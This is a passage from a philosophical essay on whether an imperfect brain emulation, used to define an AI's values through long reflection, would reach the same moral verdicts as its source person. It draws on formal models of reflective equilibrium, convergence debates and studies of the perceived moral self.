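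Hospitals accept 68% accuracy from a patient's relatives because somebody has to decide, often quickly, and the patient can't. The relatives may also have a claim to be involved even if they predict badly, and the decision mostly affects the patient. These reasons give little support to an equally inaccurate definition of an AI's values, because it would affect everyone and might be impossible to revise. But urgency could still justify relying on a poor prediction of someone's verdict, as it does in hospitals, if powerful AI were about to arrive and every alternative were worse.

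### Errors smaller than the noise

An emulation could agree with the source person as often as she agrees with herself and still be biased. Suppose that, in close calls between keeping a promise and helping more people, she chooses each side half the time. The emulation chooses to help more people 55% of the time, perhaps because of a slight chemical error like those that drugs produce. It would still agree with her in half of the cases (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45), as would an exact copy. Counting how often their answers match would therefore not reveal the bias, however many cases were compared.

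Now suppose each of them adopts the principle that fits most of their judgments. The source person is equally likely to adopt either principle. After 101 unrelated cases, the emulation has about an 84% chance of deciding that helping more people matters more than keeping promises, and after 1,001 cases the chance is over 99.9%. The bias can be detected by counting how often each of them takes each side, because over enough cases the source person's choices would be split almost evenly, while the emulation's would favor helping more people.

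## Whether slightly different minds reach the same moral conclusions

A small bias in an emulation's judgments could lead it to favor helping more people over keeping promises when the source person is evenly divided between the two. This example assumes that each of them adopts whichever principle fits most of their judgments. In a long reflection, they would also use principles to correct their judgments and meet arguments that might move them both. Even a rough emulation may reach the source person's verdict if reflection tends to bring different starting points together, but a very accurate one may not if reflection tends to drive them apart.

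### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers think of moral reflection as a search for "reflective equilibrium", a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with her judgments about particular cases, keeping those she made in circumstances suited to moral thinking. She then looks for general principles that might accommodate them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or the other, and she continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

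In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. She also believes that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but must not push a man off a bridge to stop it. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else fits her judgments about the judge and the bridge, but forbids diverting the trolley. She can reject the principle, or keep it and change her mind about the trolley.

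The method does not dictate which she should do, so critics have long suspected that it fails to bring people to agreement. According to Freivogel, some think it is too conservative, so people's initial differences survive. Others think new differences can arise because the result depends on the order in which someone revises her views. One person might have several possible equilibria, depending on the order in which she considers the arguments. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, an online post, adds that she might have none if her conclusions keep changing as she revisits old arguments.

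### A model with three weights

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. A topic is a list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical connections between them. The agent's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. Her theory, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory, given her initial commitments C₀:

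Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀).

A stands for account, which is how closely her commitments match what the theory implies. S stands for systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. F stands for faithfulness, which falls when she abandons or denies beliefs she held at the start, but not when she acquires new ones. The three weights add up to 1 and determine how much each aim counts relative to the others.

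The agent holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score. She then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that score highest, and she repeats both steps until nothing changes. If several options score equally well, she picks one at random. Every change raises the score and the number of combinations of theory and commitments is finite, so the process always stops. The result is a "full" equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

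In the trolley example, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley. She gives up one judgment and gains a simple theory that implies all her other judgments. Many people would want to look for a better principle first, but the example contains no other principles.

Beisbart and colleagues tried several starting points on a slightly larger topic with seven sentences, labelled P, Q and 3 to 7. P implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Q implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The weights were 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

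| Initial commitments | Principle at the end |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | P |
| Q, 3, 4, 5 | P |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | P or Q, depending on a random choice |
| 3, 4, 5, not 6, 7 | P |

Suppose the source person starts with judgments 3, 4 and 5, and her emulation starts with the same judgments plus a mistaken belief in theory Q. Reflection removes the mistake, because Q conflicts with 4 and theory P explains the rest. Now suppose she starts with all five judgments from 3 to 7, so that her commitments are balanced between P and Q, and the emulation has one judgment reversed. This starting error is as small as the first, but reflection doesn't remove it. If a fair coin settles ties, she would end with P in half of her reruns and Q in the other half, while the emulation would always end with P, an error in verdicts of 0.5.

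An emulation might also have the right commitments but weigh the three aims differently from the source person. Beisbart and colleagues found that small changes to the weights left these results unchanged. They also proved that if several combinations of weights lead to the same best outcomes for a given topic and starting point, so does every mixture of those combinations. An emulation that cares slightly too much about simplicity may therefore reach the same theory as the source person, but a slightly larger error could lead it to a different one.

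### Pairs that start with different commitments

Freivogel used this model to test how often agents agree. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. He analysed only the 13,621 of these 26,000 starts that led to at least one full equilibrium.

Of those 13,621 starts, 10,440 (77%) led to a single outcome. In the other 23%, the same agent could reach different outcomes depending on how ties were settled, so even an exact copy might not reach the same conclusion as the original. Both agents had a single outcome in 2,444 pairs, and the two outcomes matched in 648 of these (27%).

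Complete agreement is a demanding test, so Freivogel also checked whether the two agents' commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%. It made 27% of the incompatible pairs compatible, but it also made 17% of the compatible pairs incompatible, which is discouraging for emulation. Compatible pairs became incompatible when the only theories that fit both agents' commitments were so complicated that the agents chose simpler ones that contradicted each other.

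The amount of agreement depended on the weights, which both members of a pair always shared.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same single outcome | Compatible pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% |

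Agents agreed most often when they gave a lot of weight to having a systematic theory, and least often when they gave this little weight and stuck to their initial views. Freivogel thinks systematicity promotes agreement because few theories are both simple and wide-ranging. In a separate test, he started agents from every possible set of commitments on 30 topics. On the median topic, 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but they ended in only 22 positions. Still, on every topic, each sentence was accepted in at least one final position and denied in another.

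The 27% figure is a poor guide to how often an emulation would agree with its source person, because randomly chosen agents have much less in common than those two would. Agents who started closer together also tended to finish closer together. But a real moral inquiry involves far more than seven sentences. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium with over a hundred elements, which would allow more than 3^100 sets of commitments. He expects larger topics to produce more ties and so more possible outcomes. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) later compared four versions of the model and found that their behaviour depended heavily on the number of sentences and on the weights, but drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

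### Diverging from the same starting point

In Beisbart's model, the agent can see the whole topic at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead models agents who consider one case at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new thought experiment. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. An agent's principle consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which a case can differ from the example and still fall under the principle. With five features, there are 128 such principles, excluding those that accept or reject every case.

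The agent has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some cases. If an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the central example or change the tolerance. The researchers gave each agent a default way of handling conflicts, which she followed most or all of the time.

They ran the model with groups of ten agents who worked alone. When the agents began with different principles, they usually finished with close to ten different ones. When they began with the same principle, they still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to respond differently.

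In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, agents tended to agree only when they shared nearly everything: the starting principle, the usual way of handling conflicts, the order of the cases, the proportion of cases with intuitions, and a view of which features were most important. Even then, agreement was not guaranteed. A little randomness in how agents responded to conflicts was enough to lead them to different conclusions, even when they considered the cases in the same order.

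An emulation would share almost all of these things with its source person, so its case resembles the model's most favourable condition. The model also makes early accidents permanent, because an agent can never reconsider a case it has accepted or rejected. This rule is meant to guarantee that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but it probably makes agreement between agents harder. A person with centuries to think could reverse an early decision.

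She could also talk to other people. In a later version of the model, agents announced their decisions, and others could use these as precedents when their own intuitions and principles conflicted. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, report that groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on one principle, although the abstract *Precedent and Interpersonal Convergence in the Method of Reflective Equilibrium* notes that more contact did not guarantee agreement. Conversation only partly solves the problem for an emulation. Copies of the emulation might influence one another until they all agreed, but the source person would not be among them, and a group of copies of the source person might have settled on something else.

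People can also agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Brun and colleagues describe simulations by Richard Lohse of citizens who hold different moral doctrines but may accept the same conception of justice. Consensus was more likely when more of the doctrines implied that conception. Lohse's dissertation, *Pluralism, Consensus, and Justification*, found that agreement across a whole society required excluding both neutral and incompatible doctrines from public debate, whereas more local agreement could include the neutral ones. Similarly, an emulation is more likely to reach the original person's verdict if many principles lead to it. The emulation might become a utilitarian and the original person a Kantian, and both might still conclude that the AI should prevent torture.

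### Would fully rational people agree?

These simulations assume that moral disagreements are differences between sets of sentences that nothing in the world can settle. Some philosophers think that some moral answers are more rational than others. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that when we say there is a reason to do something, we assume that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to make her desires fit together. He took the past success of moral argument, for instance over slavery, as some evidence that such people would converge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter read him as holding that moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, is true only if rational inquirers would reach a common view.

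If Smith is right that fully rational people would reach the same moral conclusions, the fidelity threshold could be very low. It would hardly matter whose brain the engineers scanned, provided that the emulation could eventually become fully rational. But a faulty emulation might be unable to, and then Smith's view would give no reason to expect it to reach those conclusions.

David Sobel, in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), found Smith's reasons for expecting convergence unconvincing. The historical evidence can be read another way. People who argued about slavery already shared a capacity for sympathy, and many of the arguments worked by showing them that the victims deserved it. This shows that people with similar concerns can come to agree when they learn the facts, but not that someone with much weaker sympathy would be persuaded too. It therefore remains open whether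 the same argument would move a person and an emulation with slightly different concerns by the same amount.

Christiano hoped that the emulated person, who has unlimited time, could keep reflecting until her views had converged adequately. This avoids stopping too soon, but two minds can both stop changing and still disagree. Every agent in Beisbart's model eventually stops changing, yet most of Freivogel's pairs settled on different views. The emulated person could learn more by starting several copies of herself with different reading lists and checking whether they agreed. If they did, the order of the arguments probably had little influence, though the copies would still share the emulation's original errors.

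Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) asks whether differences between people might grow as they reflect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have warned that an AI with values slightly different from ours could create a future we would consider almost worthless, because a powerful AI would push the world to extremes where small differences in values matter. Carlsmith asks why the same would not be true of two humans who each developed their values through long reflection and then acted on them with enormous power. If it is true of two healthy people, it could also be true of a person and an imperfect emulation of her, although they would usually start much closer together.

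How bad it would be for an emulation to reach different moral conclusions depends on the structure of the values. Suppose the source person gives pleasure a weight of 0.51 and knowledge a weight of 0.49, and the emulation reverses the weights. If the two take the same resources to produce and more of each is always equally valuable, she would devote all resources to pleasure and the emulation would devote them all to knowledge. These futures would be completely different, but by her standards the emulation's would be 96% as good as her own (0.49/0.51). If each extra unit is worth less than the last, both would choose a mixture. With value proportional to the square root of the amount, she would give pleasure 52% of the resources and the emulation would give pleasure 48%.

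An emulation that lost a concern entirely could do far more damage. The source person might believe that a future without freedom is worthless, however much pleasure and knowledge it contains. If the emulation were indifferent to freedom, its ideal future might be worthless to that person.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), doubt that most people would converge on the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. They see more hope in partial convergence combined with bargaining. People who care about different things can often trade so that each gets most of what they want, though threats could prevent this. If the AI followed several people's verdicts instead of one, such a bargain would make small errors in one emulation less serious. But an emulation that differs from its source person would bargain for what it wants, and nobody would represent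 her. A hundred emulations built with the same faulty learning rule would also tend to make the same concessions.

### Which differences would change a verdict

An emulation could differ from the original person in what it knows, how well it reasons, what it cares about, or how it conducts the reflection. The ranking below orders these differences from least to most serious. It rests on argument because no experiment has followed any of them through years of moral thought, though simulations and short experiments support parts of it.

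| Difference | Likely effect on the verdict | Support for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Lost facts | Small if she can relearn them | Argument |
| Reasoning ability | Small above some minimum, large below it | Argument, with indirect evidence from split-brain patients |
| Disposition to stop | Large only if her views are still changing | Argument |
| Deference to others | Moderate, and in either direction | Argument and simulations |
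| Openness to argument | Large | Argument and simulations |
| Relative weight of basic concerns | Largest | Argument, with evidence from drugs on first judgments only |

An emulated person who has forgotten how many people die of malaria can look it up, and the number will then affect her reasoning as it would have affected the source person's. She can do this only if someone has put a library in the idealized computer. Some memories are harder to replace. If she has lost the memory of caring for her dying father, she can read in her old diary that she did it, but she may not recover what she learned from it about dignity or pain.

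Slower reasoning should not matter much when there is no deadline. Someone who can't hold a long argument in her head can write it down, and a poor mathematician can use a program. Miller and colleagues suggested that split-brain patients use slower thinking to make up for trouble with other people's intentions. But an emulated person who could no longer tell a good objection from a bad one would not know when she needed help, and extra centuries might only give her more time to build on mistakes. Nobody knows how much reasoning ability she would need to avoid this. It probably differs between questions, since it takes less ability to see that torture is bad than to assess arguments about infinite populations.

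If the emulated person's views keep changing, her conclusion depends on when she stops reflecting. Suppose the original person would favour one theory from year 150 to year 200 and its rival for the next 50 years. An emulation that became satisfied and stopped in year 190 would reach a different conclusion from an original who continued to year 210, even if they agreed in every year they were both reflecting. If their views had settled by year 100, stopping at different times would have no effect. Stopping too early could undermine Christiano's hope of adequate convergence, because the emulated person decides what counts as adequate, and an impatient one might accept a short period of stability.

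Deference can correct errors or introduce them. An emulated person who trusts her colleagues will more readily accept that she has misread an argument, but she will also more readily adopt their values. If they are her own copies, she may mistake their agreement for independent support. Philosophers disagree about how much deference is reasonable. Brun and colleagues summarise a proposal by Folke Tersman that people should not rely on a moral judgment if others who are equally well placed to judge reject it. This removes some sources of disagreement, but as Tersman acknowledges, it also leaves fewer judgments for choosing between theories, so more than one theory may fit. An emulation slightly more deferential than the source person might discard the judgment that would have decided between the theories.

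Openness to argument affects how she responds to every argument, so it also determines whether she corrects her other errors. In the model, it corresponds roughly to a low weight on faithfulness. Two sets of Freivogel's simulations gave systematicity a weight of 0.20. In these, 31% of pairs agreed when the weight on faithfulness was 0.10, and 24% agreed when it was 0.25. The weight on account also differed, so faithfulness may not explain all of this difference. An emulation that is too stubborn may never give up a mistaken judgment, while one that is too open might accept a clever argument for a terrible conclusion when the source person would have trusted her sense that something had gone wrong.

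Basic concerns come last in the table because it is hard to see what would correct them. They include how much she cares about strangers compared with her family, or about fairness compared with total welfare. A new fact changes which actions serve these concerns but need not change their strength, and an argument for caring more about strangers usually appeals to something she already cares about. The citalopram experiment suggests that a difference in these concerns can also be hard for the person herself to notice, though nobody knows whether it would last through a long reflection. If Smith is right about convergence, reasoning would eventually correct these differences too, and they would belong near the top of the table with the lost facts.

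### How the threshold depends on the question

Even an error in basic concerns changes a verdict only if the verdict was close enough. Suppose that, after reflection, the source person's support for one principle exceeds her support for its rival by a margin m, with support measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An emulation's margin differs from hers by an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The verdict flips if the error is larger than m and favours the rival, which has a probability of

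Φ(−m/0.05),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The table also shows what happens if the emulation has a bias of 0.05 towards the rival as well as the random error. The last column gives the largest standard deviation that would keep the risk of a flip to 1% or less if there were no bias.

| Margin | Chance of a flip | Chance with bias | Largest error for a 1% risk |
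|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34% | 73% | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 50% | 0.021 |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 16% | 0.043 |
| 0.20 | 0.003% (about 3 in 100,000) | 0.13% | 0.086 |

The same emulation is therefore almost certain to be right about a question with a margin of 0.20, but only somewhat better than a coin toss on one with a margin of 0.02. To have the same 1% risk on both questions, it would need to be ten times as accurate on the closer one. A single fidelity threshold for all moral questions would be much too strict for some and too lenient for others.

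An emulation built to this standard has a 34% chance of favouring the wrong principle, so rerunning the same emulation would not reduce that chance. Building 25 emulations with independent errors and averaging their margins would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01 and the chance of favouring the wrong principle at a margin of 0.02 to 2.3%. But if all 25 came from one scan and one theory of how neurons learn, they would share many of their errors, and averaging would not remove those.

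Christiano's definition requires verdicts on a great many questions, because the emulated person has to say how good every possible outcome would be. If 50 unrelated questions each had a margin of 0.10, each verdict would have a 97.7% chance of staying the same, but the chance of at least one flip would be about 68%. Some flips would hardly matter, but others could be disastrous, since a person may be almost evenly divided between two principles that recommend completely different futures. For example, she might find the case for creating vast numbers of happy people only slightly weaker than the case against.

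The margins that matter are also those at the end of reflection, which nobody can measure today. A question that divides people now might become easy after a century of thought, and one that seems settled might turn out to depend on closely balanced considerations. Reflection makes the emulation and the original person less likely to disagree on a question if it uncovers considerations that move both in the same direction by more than it magnifies the difference between them.

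The definition could reduce the danger by not making the AI choose a single principle. If the source person's support is 0.51 for one principle and 0.49 for the other, an error of 0.05 in the margin could change this to 0.485 and 0.515. An AI that adopted the principle with more support would then adopt the other one, but an AI that gave each principle influence in proportion to its support would change its priorities only slightly. It would need a way to compare how much is at stake according to each principle, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

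## When an altered reflection is still the person's own

Moral reflection is meant to change people's minds. If an emulated person thinks for three hundred years and reaches views that would startle the source person, that does not necessarily mean something went wrong. Comparing the emulation's verdicts with those the source person would have reached measures accuracy, but it cannot determine how large a difference she could accept and still call the verdict hers, or whether she should defer to a much-changed version of herself at all.

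Suppose the source person believes today that she owes distant strangers very little, and after a century her emulation concludes that she owes them almost as much as she owes her own family. A good argument may have persuaded the emulated person. An error in the model may instead have made her more averse to other people's pain, much as citalopram did in Crockett's experiment. Or the error may have made her receptive to an argument that would not have persuaded the source person.

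This conclusion could still count as the source person's own by at least four standards: her own brain might have reached it, every change of mind on the way came from a reason, she would endorse the process if she saw it, or the conclusion is good enough no matter who reached it.

### What her own brain could have concluded

An emulation's verdict still counts as the source person's own if it lies within the range of verdicts her brain could have produced. The emulation's errors have then changed the verdict no more than chance events in her brain could have, and people don't disown a belief because a few synapses failed by chance on the day they formed it. This standard also requires no theory of what counts as a good reason.

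Taken literally, though, this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose the source person would reach some strange verdict once in 1,000 reruns, and the emulation reaches it 400 times in 1,000. Each of those 400 verdicts lies within her range, yet the emulation's error causes nearly all of them. The obvious fix is to compare frequencies. Let p be the share of her reruns that end in a given verdict, and q the emulation's share. If q is larger than p, at most p/q of the emulation's runs that end in that verdict can have a counterpart among hers. Here the limit is 0.001/0.4, or 1 in 400. If she would reach a verdict in 30 of 100 reruns and the emulation reaches it in 38, the limit is about 79%.

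Even with this repair, the standard doesn't exclude the ways the person herself could go wrong. After centuries of isolation she herself might become resentful, and a verdict she reached out of spite would be within her range. One could count only the reruns in good conditions, but then somebody has to decide which conditions are good. In an essay on the limits of idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that the kind of reflection someone would set up might depend on the weather, her breakfast or the order in which she had read certain books. Her opinion about which of these occasions represents her best might depend on similar accidents.

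### Changes that came through reasons

Some changes of mind are clearly for the better. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it contains poison. Someone else wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Carlsmith adds a moral case, in which a woman who wants to raise average happiness learns that this goal has strange implications and decides to care about total happiness instead. If every difference between the source person and her emulation had arisen this way, she would seem to have no grounds for complaint. But she might object to a change caused by a badly modelled receptor, because it would have happened whatever the arguments were.

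Reasons are hard to separate from other influences when the subject is values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. He considers testing for brainwashing by asking whether the same method of persuasion would work for any message, as a sufficiently gifted orator's might. But people grow attached to whichever town they were raised in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel may also work only because of what it says, in which case the test might not flag it.

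To judge an emulation, it may be enough to ask whether the novel would have moved the source person by the same amount, without settling whether it gives readers good reasons. If it would have, the emulation has copied her faithfully, whatever one thinks of the result. If the novel converts the emulated person only because her sympathy is slightly weaker than the source person's, the error caused the change, even though it happened through reading. This standard can test fidelity, but either person could still be persuaded by the novel for bad reasons.

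Requiring every change to come through reasons is also too strict. People change after a bereavement, or because they fall in love with someone with Stoic views, and they would not always describe this as responding to a reason. An emulation that changed only in response to arguments would be more rational than the source person, and therefore a poor copy of her.

### Why consult an improved self

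Even changes that come through reasons need a justification if the changed person's attitudes are to replace the original ones. David Enoch raised this problem in 2005 for philosophers who think a person's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, but who consult the attitudes she would have if better informed. Sobel (2009) sets out and answers the challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Enoch compares idealizing a person to replacing the batteries in a watch. New batteries make sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, it would always be right, and new batteries could not make it more accurate. Similarly, improving a person's judgment makes sense if she is trying to detect values that exist independently of her. If her attitudes create the values, Enoch sees no good reason to consult any attitudes except the ones she has.

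Sobel replies with the example of finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester can make these improvements without knowing which flavour will win or believing that any flavour is objectively best. The improvements give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour. Someone who wants a thing only because she misunderstands it does not, in one sense, really want that thing. Enoch had already conceded that his objection does not damage views that openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. He later answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

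Sobel's reply supports giving an emulated person facts, vivid experience and time. It does not support an error that makes her more averse to harm, because the error does not give her a more accurate idea of what the harm is like. Carlsmith points out that the reply also covers less than most proposals need. Someone with full information can know what would happen if she favoured fairness over welfare, but she may still not know which to favour. Much of a long reflection would consist of settling such conflicts. Sobel is also defending an account of what is good for a person, which is a much narrower matter than how an AI should treat everybody.

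### Whether she would endorse the process

A person has some authority over which changes to her are improvements. She might accept an emulation that forgot her French, but not one that lost her anger at injustice. If she would approve of the whole process after seeing it, including its errors, there is a good case for calling the emulation's verdict hers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" is that an AI would act on an idealized version of people's wishes. It likewise appeals to what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were.

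Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) gives a reason to doubt that people would, or should, defer to such a version of themselves. It begins with choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life. Whichever life she chooses, the person will come to value some of what it contains. Norlin's (1995) review of the article picks out two arguments, one of which is that a person's fully informed self, acting as her adviser, may not care about the same things she does. For example, the adviser has to empathize with the person's friends to grasp how much it hurts them when she lists their faults. If the person lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may leave her unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

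Rosati's other argument is that no single adviser could fully appreciate very different lives. Living with sympathetic attention to others feels different from living with resolute obtuseness, and only a certain sort of person can appreciate either. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Sobel had earlier made a similar point using first kisses, since someone who has experienced many kisses can no longer experience one as a first. On an idealized computer, a new copy could live each life and write a report, but whoever read the reports would still have to compare lives she had not lived.

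Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is puzzling to imagine, and that her arguments don't count against a more modest adviser who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) answers the worry about authority by treating someone's ideals as part of her motivations, so a woman who lacks empathy but wishes she had more has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser. These replies favour an emulated person whose abilities stay fairly close to the source person's. Carlsmith describes a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light among tiny mirrors and who can't explain the attraction. He trusts this version less than an imaginary ghost that can observe all of space and time but is not much cleverer than he is.

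The endorsement standard also depends on when the person gives her approval. If she approves beforehand, her present opinions about how to reflect cannot be corrected, although they may be as mistaken as her other opinions and may conflict with one another. If she approves afterwards, almost any process will pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips can look back and approve of the brainwashing, because it led her to what she now thinks matters.

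In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggested avoiding both problems by taking small steps, where the person at each stage approves only the next improvement. Early steps might remove the threat of extinction or give her more time, and most people would trust a less harried version of themselves to choose the next step. He acknowledged that this stops helping once the obvious faults are gone, and that even the simple steps involve value judgments. Small steps can also hide drift, as they could in his chains of delegates. Carlsmith also sees no natural place to stop adding checks. If ten copies of him had to approve each step after a thousand years of thought, he would wonder why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

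### Failures that people can name from outside

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argued that indirect normativity cannot define human values, because people can already describe how its idealized process might fail. The people inside it might give in to social pressure, or the strange surroundings might twist them unpredictably. Its designers might say that their precautions should prevent this but cannot guarantee it. It makes sense to worry that the process might get human values wrong, so "human values" must mean something other than whatever the process concludes.

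One participant replied that the idealized people could think of these failures too. They could isolate part of their community, examine it from outside, and fix whatever they found. Armstrong thought this put too much trust in people who were not him. They might never think of a problem that he had noticed, or might notice it only after it had changed them. Another participant suggested that the designers need only make sure the people know the most important considerations at the start, and can leave them to work out the rest. Armstrong agreed and added that a theory of human values would supply some of those considerations directly.

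Armstrong is right about what the words mean, but designers could still adopt the definition as a decision rule. Courts treat a jury's verdict as settling whether someone is guilty in law, even though people can describe how juries go wrong. Courts can do this partly because verdicts can be appealed. Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest against a definition that, once fixed, gives no living person a way to object.

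### Good enough, whoever reached it

People who have to live with an AI's decisions may care much more about whether the decisions are good than about whose reflection produced them. A good verdict from a poor copy would be better than a terrible one from a perfect copy. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes, the source person's brain is like the watch in Enoch's comparison. It is an instrument for finding those truths, and changing it to make it more accurate is no more objectionable than replacing a watch's batteries.

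This standard is circular in the way Kosoy described, because it requires a measure of goodness that the reflection was supposed to supply. It would also let the designers replace the source person with anyone whose conclusions they preferred.

A rough measure could still rule out disasters, though, as in Kosoy's more relaxed standard. Carlsmith expects his possible idealized selves to disagree about a great deal, but none that he finds remotely plausible wants to torture cats or devote the world's resources to eating bricks. Such agreement could set a minimum that any verdict has to meet. It would still matter whether a verdict that met the minimum was the source person's, because reasonable people disagree about such verdicts and she has something of her own to contribute.

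### When other people say that someone has changed

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments on which changes make someone seem like a different person. In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident. In different versions, he wakes up unchanged, unable to recognize objects, without desires, without memories, or without a moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

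In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person taking it, from 0% to 100%. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend again after 40 years and rated how much various changes in the friend would alter his true self.

| What has changed | Brain surgery (1 to 7) | Pill | Old friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.8 | 61% | 62% |
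| Personality unrelated to morality | not tested | 52% | 45% |
| Memory | 3.7 | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 3.7 | 40% | 31% |
| Perception or recognizing objects | 2.7 | 38% | 30% |
| Nothing | 2.3 | not tested | not tested |

Moral changes had the largest effect each time, but even Jim's complete loss of conscience scored 4.8, only slightly past the neutral point of 4. The kind of memory also mattered. A pill that removed traumatic memories scored 66%, about as much as one that removed empathy, while one that removed memories of commuting scored 22%. Feldman and Wong (2025) report a successful replication in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*.

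Strohminger (2015), again working with Nichols, studied real illnesses. They recruited 248 people close to a patient, mostly spouses, through online support groups. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory. Another 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest or indifferent to others, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how far each of 64 traits had changed. They also answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. The researchers analyzed the 15 traits most closely related to morality and the 15 least related to it.

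The average ratings were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 meant that the patient was completely the same person underneath. The three illnesses interfered with daily life to a similar degree, so overall severity does not explain the difference. In a statistical model that included several symptoms at once, a change of one standard deviation in moral traits was associated with a change of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity. Trouble with language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect. But the same person rated both the patient's morality and the patient's identity, so a general feeling of estrangement could have influenced both ratings.

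These findings suggest that the source person's family would probably accept an emulation that had forgotten her commute but reject one that had lost her compassion. But the findings cannot settle whether the emulation's moral verdict is hers. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* describes a criticism by Starmans and Bloom (2018), who think this research confuses being the same person with being similar. Reflection that works properly may make someone much less similar to her old self. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, moral improvement also disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does, so relatives might reject an emulated person who had become kinder for good reasons.

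The relatives' opinions would also depend on their own ethics. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) found in a review of the research that people tend to think of the true self as good. If two relatives disagree about what the rich owe the poor, one might therefore think a verdict expresses the woman's true self while the other thinks the same verdict is not hers at all. The experiments also concerned injuries, pills, ageing and imaginary transfers of the soul, and none concerned someone who had changed her mind by thinking.

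### An emulation without the brain's noise

An emulation whose synapses never fail at random can differ from the source person even if every other part of it is exact. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 15 units, and its input varies randomly around an average of 14 with a standard deviation of 1. The input exceeds the threshold about 16% of the time. If engineers replace the noise with its average, the input stays at 14 and the neuron never fires. The emulated person might therefore never notice a weak consideration that the source person occasionally notices.

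The four standards give different answers about this emulation, and about other awkward cases.

| Case | Her brain's range | Reasons | Endorsement | Good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noise-free emulation reaches her most common verdict | Counts, but too frequent | Probably counts | Depends on how she sees her doubts | Same as for her own verdict |
| A modelling error makes the emulation care more about strangers | Counts as far as the frequencies match | Fails | Counts if she wishes she cared more | Probably counts |
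| A perfect copy reads the novel and becomes an egoist | Counts | Disputed | Probably fails if she judges as an altruist | Probably fails |
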